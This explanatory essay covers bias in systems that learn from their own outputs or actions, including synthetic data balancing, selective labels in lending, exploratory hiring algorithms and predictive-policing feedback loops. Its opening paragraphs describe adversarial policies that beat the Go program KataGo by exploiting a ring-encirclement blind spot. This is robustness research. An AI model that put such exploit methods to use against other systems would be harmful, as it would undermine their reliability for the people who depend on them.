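KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by self-play. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that this opponent won more than 97% of its games despite not being good at Go. The opponent let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method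 and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this fix, repeated training against new opponents, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every version tested, mostly with variations on the ring.

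The rules had scored all of KataGo's practice games correctly. Its weakness came from gaps in that practice, because two copies of the same program seldom built such rings against each other. The case is only an analogy for a performance gap between social groups, but a tutoring program that practised on conversations with copies of itself might likewise get little practice with pupils who write in a minority dialect. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which generate their own puzzles, could develop similar gaps.

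### Synthetic data balanced on purpose

Generated data has one clear advantage over collected data because developers can decide what it contains. If a model writes 1,000 stories about nurses and 800 feature women, a developer can keep all 200 about men and a random 200 about women. This balances the numbers, but the stories may still show men being promoted more often than women.

Tiwald and Ebert (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, added a fairness requirement to the training of a data generator. They used it to produce an artificial version of American census data that kept most relationships between the variables while controlling for gender and racial bias. Predictive models trained on the original and artificial data gave different scores, as intended. Both researchers worked for MOSTLY AI, a company that makes synthetic data.

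*Beyond Privacy* (2023) argues that a publisher of synthetic data can guarantee the fairness of any model trained on it. That claim is too strong for models that have already learned from other data, and balancing the data may not be enough to make a model fair. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, balancing racial groups during pretraining did not remove the differences in false alarms between them.

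Wyllie and colleagues used their chains of models to test balancing the training data inside a loop. For each training batch, a program drew a quarter to a third more examples than it needed and tried to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label. It filled any remaining places at random. In the chains of classifiers, this reduced unfairness on three of four datasets. On coloured digits, one measure, which compares error rates, began to worsen after the 15th generation while another kept improving. The measure that worsened relies on the original labels, which the researchers had deliberately skewed in favour of one group.

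Balancing did not make the classifiers fairer on the fourth dataset, FairFace, which contains faces of seven racial groups. The generator produced mostly White faces and hardly any usable ones of the other six groups. Suppose a batch of 140 should contain 20 faces from each group, and the generator produces one group only 2% of the time. A pool of 175 pictures will then contain three or four faces from that group, so most of its 20 places stay unfilled. Reusing the same few faces can also multiply any errors in them.

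The quotas also depended on human labels, because the model that assigned each face to a group had trained on faces that people had labelled.

### What has to come from outside the loop

A model's unfiltered output contains no information about the world that the model had not already learned. A generator that has seen few faces of some group cannot supply the missing variety, however many pictures it makes. People have to collect real examples, and Taori and Hashimoto's bound can be used to estimate how many. The largest possible bias is twice the error of a single round if people supply half of each round's new data, five times that error if they supply a fifth, and 100 times if they supply 1%.

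The choice of real examples to add also matters. Wei and colleagues set a target for frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of a model's pictures, although the model's simulated users initially preferred planes. They compared adding real data that covered all ten kinds of object equally with adding a mixture chosen to meet the target cheaply. They invented the costs, assuming that rarer pictures are more expensive to collect.

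| Real data | Share of training data from the model (%) | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 41,000 | 5.9 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 65,600 | 9.7 |
| Chosen mixture | 67 | 44,043 | 8.4 |

The chosen mixture met the target with less than half as much real data as the equal mixture that also met it. The ways a text can stereotype people are harder to count than frogs and ships, so a similar plan for social bias would first need good measurements.

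Those measurements have to use data from outside the loop too. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier on labels from the one before it, accuracy was close to 100% and the difference in error rates between groups was close to zero. But on the original data, accuracy had fallen and the difference had grown.

People also have to choose the target distribution. Wyllie and colleagues used equal shares for every group for simplicity, but they warn that no distribution is a neutral choice of the best mixture of people for a task.

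## Whether data gathered by acting in the world is less biased

A system that acts in the world gains new information about it, unlike a model that trains only on its own text. A lender that approves a loan finds out whether the borrower repays it, and repayment is the kind of measured consequence that Silver and Sutton want to use as a reward. Such results can correct a prejudice that no existing record contradicts, but they can also strengthen it, because the system's own decisions determine whose results it sees.

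### Outcomes that nobody observed

The missing repayment data for refused applicants is an example of the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court that wants to predict which defendants will miss their trial has outcomes only for those whom judges released. The problem also arises in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial audits, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

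The unknown outcomes can make up most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American company that arranges personal loans. Only 53,367 of them led to loans, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. LendingClub arranged no loans for the roughly 46% of applicants whose credit scores were below its minimum of 660.

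Relabelling cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid, because they have no repayment label to correct. Self-supervised learning cannot show this either. A model could learn from all the applications how income, debt and employment are related, but the applications do not contain the missing repayment outcomes.

One option is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar people who did receive loans. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) tried this on consumer loans, using simulated outcomes so that the correct answers were known. A model that used such estimates ranked applicants more accurately than any model that learned only from funded loans. But the method needs borrowers who resemble the refused applicants, and LendingClub had no borrowers with credit scores below 660.

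### How exploration corrects a wrong refusal

Suppose a lender earns $250 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $1,000 on each default, so it breaks even when 80% repay. It believes that only 70% of applicants from some group would repay, when the true figure is 90%. It refuses them all, so it never sees a result that contradicts its belief. If it instead believed 90% and the truth was 70%, it would lend, and the defaults would soon reveal the error. Without exploration, mistakes against a group therefore tend to last longer than mistakes in its favour.

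Now suppose the lender approves 50 of the group's next 1,000 applicants at random. If 45 repay, it makes $6,250 and has good reason to lend to the rest. If its original belief was right, about 35 repay, the lender loses $6,250, and 15 people default on loans they would not otherwise have had.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds in a mathematical model that approval thresholds can stay too high, excluding too many minority applicants, unless lenders explore by approving some people below the threshold. Its method keeps the cost of exploration down by limiting how far below the threshold a lender goes and how often. For example, a lender with a threshold of 660 might approve one in ten applicants with scores from 620 to 659, though it would still learn nothing about people below 620.

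*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses synthetic data to test three ways of choosing whom to approve. A lender can choose at random among applicants the model is uncertain about, favour those with a higher predicted chance of repayment, or consider only those whose confidence interval includes the approval threshold. Favouring likely repayers should reduce defaults, but it also gives the fewest trial loans to the people the model underrates most.

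### An exploring algorithm for job interviews

Some of the best evidence from real records concerns hiring. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both started with records from 2016 and 2017, then learned from the results of their own choices between January 2018 and April 2019. The supervised algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring one added a bonus for uncertainty:

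score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants who differ more from those in the training data. Suppose Anna has a predicted chance of 30% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and Maria has 25% with an uncertainty of 5. Their scores are 33.9 and 34.8, so Maria gets the interview. Once the training data includes more people like Maria, the uncertainty in her prediction might fall to 2 points. If the new results left her predicted chance at 25%, her score would be 28.9 and Anna would come first.

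| | Human recruiters | Supervised algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic people among those selected (%) | 9.4 | 4.2 | 24.3 |
| Women among those selected (%) | 34 | 41 | 38 |
| Selected people whom the company would hire (%) | 10 | 32 | 27 |

Both algorithms selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters selected. The supervised algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, even though it learned from its own choices. Only the exploring algorithm selected more Black and Hispanic applicants, because it deliberately tried people whose prospects were uncertain.

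Some of the rise to 24.3% may be temporary, since Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Li and colleagues point out that the bonuses shrink as the algorithm learns, so the gains will last only if these applicants prove as strong as others. In a simulation where applicant quality changed, exploration helped the algorithm learn about the changes more effectively.

The study replayed old records, so the algorithms could learn only about people whom recruiters had interviewed. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received five results. The researchers estimated the algorithms' hiring rates in the table from similar applicants who had been interviewed. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed strengths that the records left out. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned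 applications to recruiters at random. Applicants who passed a strict recruiter were no more likely to be hired than those who passed a lenient one, so recruiters do not seem to have noticed such strengths.

A greater concern for social bias is that the company's staff decided whom to hire. If they were prejudiced, the algorithm would learn to predict their prejudice, however much it explored. Among a small number of employees, its scores correlated more strongly with later performance ratings and promotions than did those from a model of the recruiters' choices. This is mildly reassuring, but managers' opinions affect ratings and promotions too.

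### What exploration costs the people involved

When the number of interviews is fixed, giving one to an applicant whose ability is uncertain means taking it from someone else who may be better qualified. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies this conflict as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the option it chose. The options could be groups of loan applicants. The researchers call a learner fair if, with high probability, it is never more likely to choose a worse option than a better one, even while it is still learning.

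Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each group's repayment rate and gives groups the same chance of a loan until their intervals separate. Suppose the intervals are 60–80% for group A, 50–65% for B, 40–52% for C and 20–30% for D. A might be no better than B, and B might be no better than C, so all three get the same chance and D gets a lower one, even though A is clearly better than C.

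This caution slows learning. An ordinary algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to k, the number of groups, before it does reasonably well, whereas a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. With ten groups, k³ is 1,000. Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can avoid this slowdown. The exploring algorithm for job interviews breaks their rule because, when two applicants have the same predicted chance, it favours the one whose prediction is less certain.

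In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues extended the rule to decisions that affect later opportunities. Their proof uses a row of states in which one action moves the system forward one state and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except that the last may give 1. Until the system has observed the last reward, it has no evidence of which action is better, so the fairness rule requires it to choose between them at random with equal probability. With 11 states, it needs ten forward moves in a row to reach the end, a chance of 1 in 1,024. With 21 states, the chance is about 1 in a million. An algorithm without this rule could move forward every time and observe the last reward.

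A looser rule, which forbids favouring an option only if it is substantially worse, makes learning feasible with many states, but the time needed still grows exponentially with how far ahead the system must plan. Jabbari and colleagues still take the strict rule seriously because unfairness during learning "may badly mistreat the training population", especially if the learning never ends.

Even the strict rule gives limited protection. A system satisfies it if it favours group A whenever A is better and chooses at random whenever B is better. The rule also does not cover the harm to a borrower who receives an experimental loan and defaults.

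### Drug policing in Oakland

Exploration corrects a mistake only if the system looks where it does not expect to find much. Police forces that use crime-prediction software tend instead to send officers to places with many recorded crimes. The officers then record more crimes there, and the software trains on the new records.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's make-up. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

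Lum and Isaac then applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, to the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. When they assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would happen there.

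The study was a simulation, and PredPol's software did not direct any of these patrols. Some readers objected that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked, that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. In PredPol's favour, The Markup (2021) notes that the company's founders reported similar arrest rates for people of colour in Los Angeles whether software or human analysts directed the patrols. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but analysts often use the same police records, so both could be biased.

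### The urn model, worked by hand

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a district, and each ball for a recorded incident. Every day, the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the district its colour stands for. If they find an incident there, they add another ball of that colour.

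Suppose a patrol records 0.10 incidents per visit in the north district and 0.12 in the south, and these rates reflect the true amount of crime. Patrols sent in proportion to crime would go north 45% of the time and south 55%. The urn starts with 45 north balls and 55 south balls, so the records are accurate at first.

Out of 1,000 visits, 450 go north and yield 45 incidents, while 550 go south and yield 66. The south now supplies 59.5% of the new records, because it has both more crime per visit and more visits. If the police plan each year's patrols from the previous year's records alone, the ratio of south to north patrols grows by a factor of 1.2 every year:

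| Year | Patrols sent south (%) | Patrols sent south with the correction below (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 59.5 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 75.3 | 54.5 |
| 11 | 88.3 | 54.5 |
| 21 | 97.9 | 54.5 |

The drift is much slower if the police keep all their old records. The south's share reaches about 58% after 1,000 visits, 66% after 10,000 and 74% after 100,000. Ensign and colleagues prove that every patrol in the urn model still eventually goes to the district with the higher rate, even when the rates are 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the initial records, and the police never learn that the districts are alike.

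The researchers assume that patrols should match each district's share of crime. A reinforcement learning system rewarded for each recorded incident would instead do best by sending all 1,000 patrols south, which yields 120 incidents compared with about 111 for the proportional split. Even with exact estimates of both crime rates, such a system could leave the north without patrols.

Police can correct the bias by discounting incidents from districts that patrols visit often. When 45% of visits go north and 55% go south, they keep each northern incident with a probability of 0.55 and each southern one with a probability of 0.45. Of the first year's 45 northern and 66 southern incidents, they keep about 24.8 and 29.7 on average. The south accounts for 54.5% of the kept incidents, which is its true share. Dividing each district's incidents by its number of visits gives the same result. Both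 methods need some visits to each district, and the estimates are unreliable if one district gets very few.

Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland districts. If patrols had been in proportion to estimated drug use, 56.7% would have gone to the district with more of it. The uncorrected urn model moved towards sending all patrols there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. When they also corrected the records fed to PredPol's algorithm, its predictions were still noisy but varied around the right share.

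Residents' reports can limit the drift, because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the reports match the true rates and count as much as patrol records, the south ends up with 56.8% of patrols even without the correction. But people in some districts report fewer crimes, for example because they distrust the police. If northern residents report only half their incidents, and the police combine these reports equally with fully corrected patrol records, the south gets 61.5% of patrols. Discounting by visits cannot remove this error, because the visits did not cause it. It also cannot remove the error that arises when officers stop more people, and so record more offences, on each visit to one district.

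Recent work suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime records from Baltimore and again found feedback loops, but these did not consistently disadvantage Black neighbourhoods. Prediction software was fairer at first than patrolling known hotspots, though its bias usually grew faster. The simulation assumed that residents of every neighbourhood report crimes at the same rate, so it could not test the effect of unequal reporting.

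### Accurate predictions in an unequal world

A system can also measure everything correctly and still prolong the effects of past discrimination. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how loans change borrowers' later credit scores. In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. In one version, the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The average results for three kinds of applicant are:

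| Chance of repayment | Change in credit score | Lender's profit (1 = profit on a repaid loan) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.50 |
| 75% | +18.8 | −0.25 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.50 |

Applicants with a 75% chance of repaying would gain from a loan on average, but a lender that maximises profit refuses them. Suppose past discrimination has left one group with less savings, so only 30% of its members have a 90% chance of repaying, compared with 60% of the other group. Everyone else has a 75% chance. The lender uses the same threshold for both groups and predicts every applicant's chance correctly. Average credit scores rise by 15.8 points in the poorer group and 31.5 in the richer one, so the gap widens by almost 16 points.

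Exploration would not help, because the lender already knows that 75% of the refused applicants would repay. Its decisions follow from its aim, which gives no weight to the borrowers' future.

Requiring equal approval rates could help in this example, since the extra loans would go to people with a 75% chance of repaying. If they went to people with a 50% chance, the borrowers would lose on average. Liu and colleagues tested this rule on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When they set the lender's loss on a default at four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. At ten times, the lender approved fewer risky loans and the average did not fall. The rule is also more likely to help when a lender underestimates a group's scores, because the lender then refuses more people who would benefit.

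The researchers propose an alternative in which the lender maximises the disadvantaged group's gain in credit score while limiting its own loss of profit. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a way to learn such effects from past outcomes, partly through reinforcement learning. Acting in the world can then reduce inequality, but someone has to decide to include the borrowers' gains in the lender's objective.

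### When acting corrects a bias

A lender may refuse the same people for quite different reasons, and exploration affects each case differently. In this invented example, the lender needs an 80% repayment rate and expects 70% from the group it refuses:

| Reason for the lender's estimate of 70% | True repayment rate | Rate recorded after trial loans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has made too few loans to the group | 90% | 90% | It starts lending |
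| Its staff record the group's late payments as defaults | 90% | 70% | It keeps refusing |
| Past discrimination has left the group with less money | 70% | 70% | It keeps refusing |

Exploration corrects the estimate only where the lender lacked data. In the other two cases, the trial loans seem to confirm that refusing the group was right. The lender cannot distinguish unfair records from real poverty by making more trial loans, because both give a rate of 70%. An auditor would have to check the payments against another source, such as bank statements.

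The auditor also needs to know each applicant's group, which lenders often do not record. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company with 125,345 loan applicants from 2021 to 2023, had to use estimates of applicants' race and gender.
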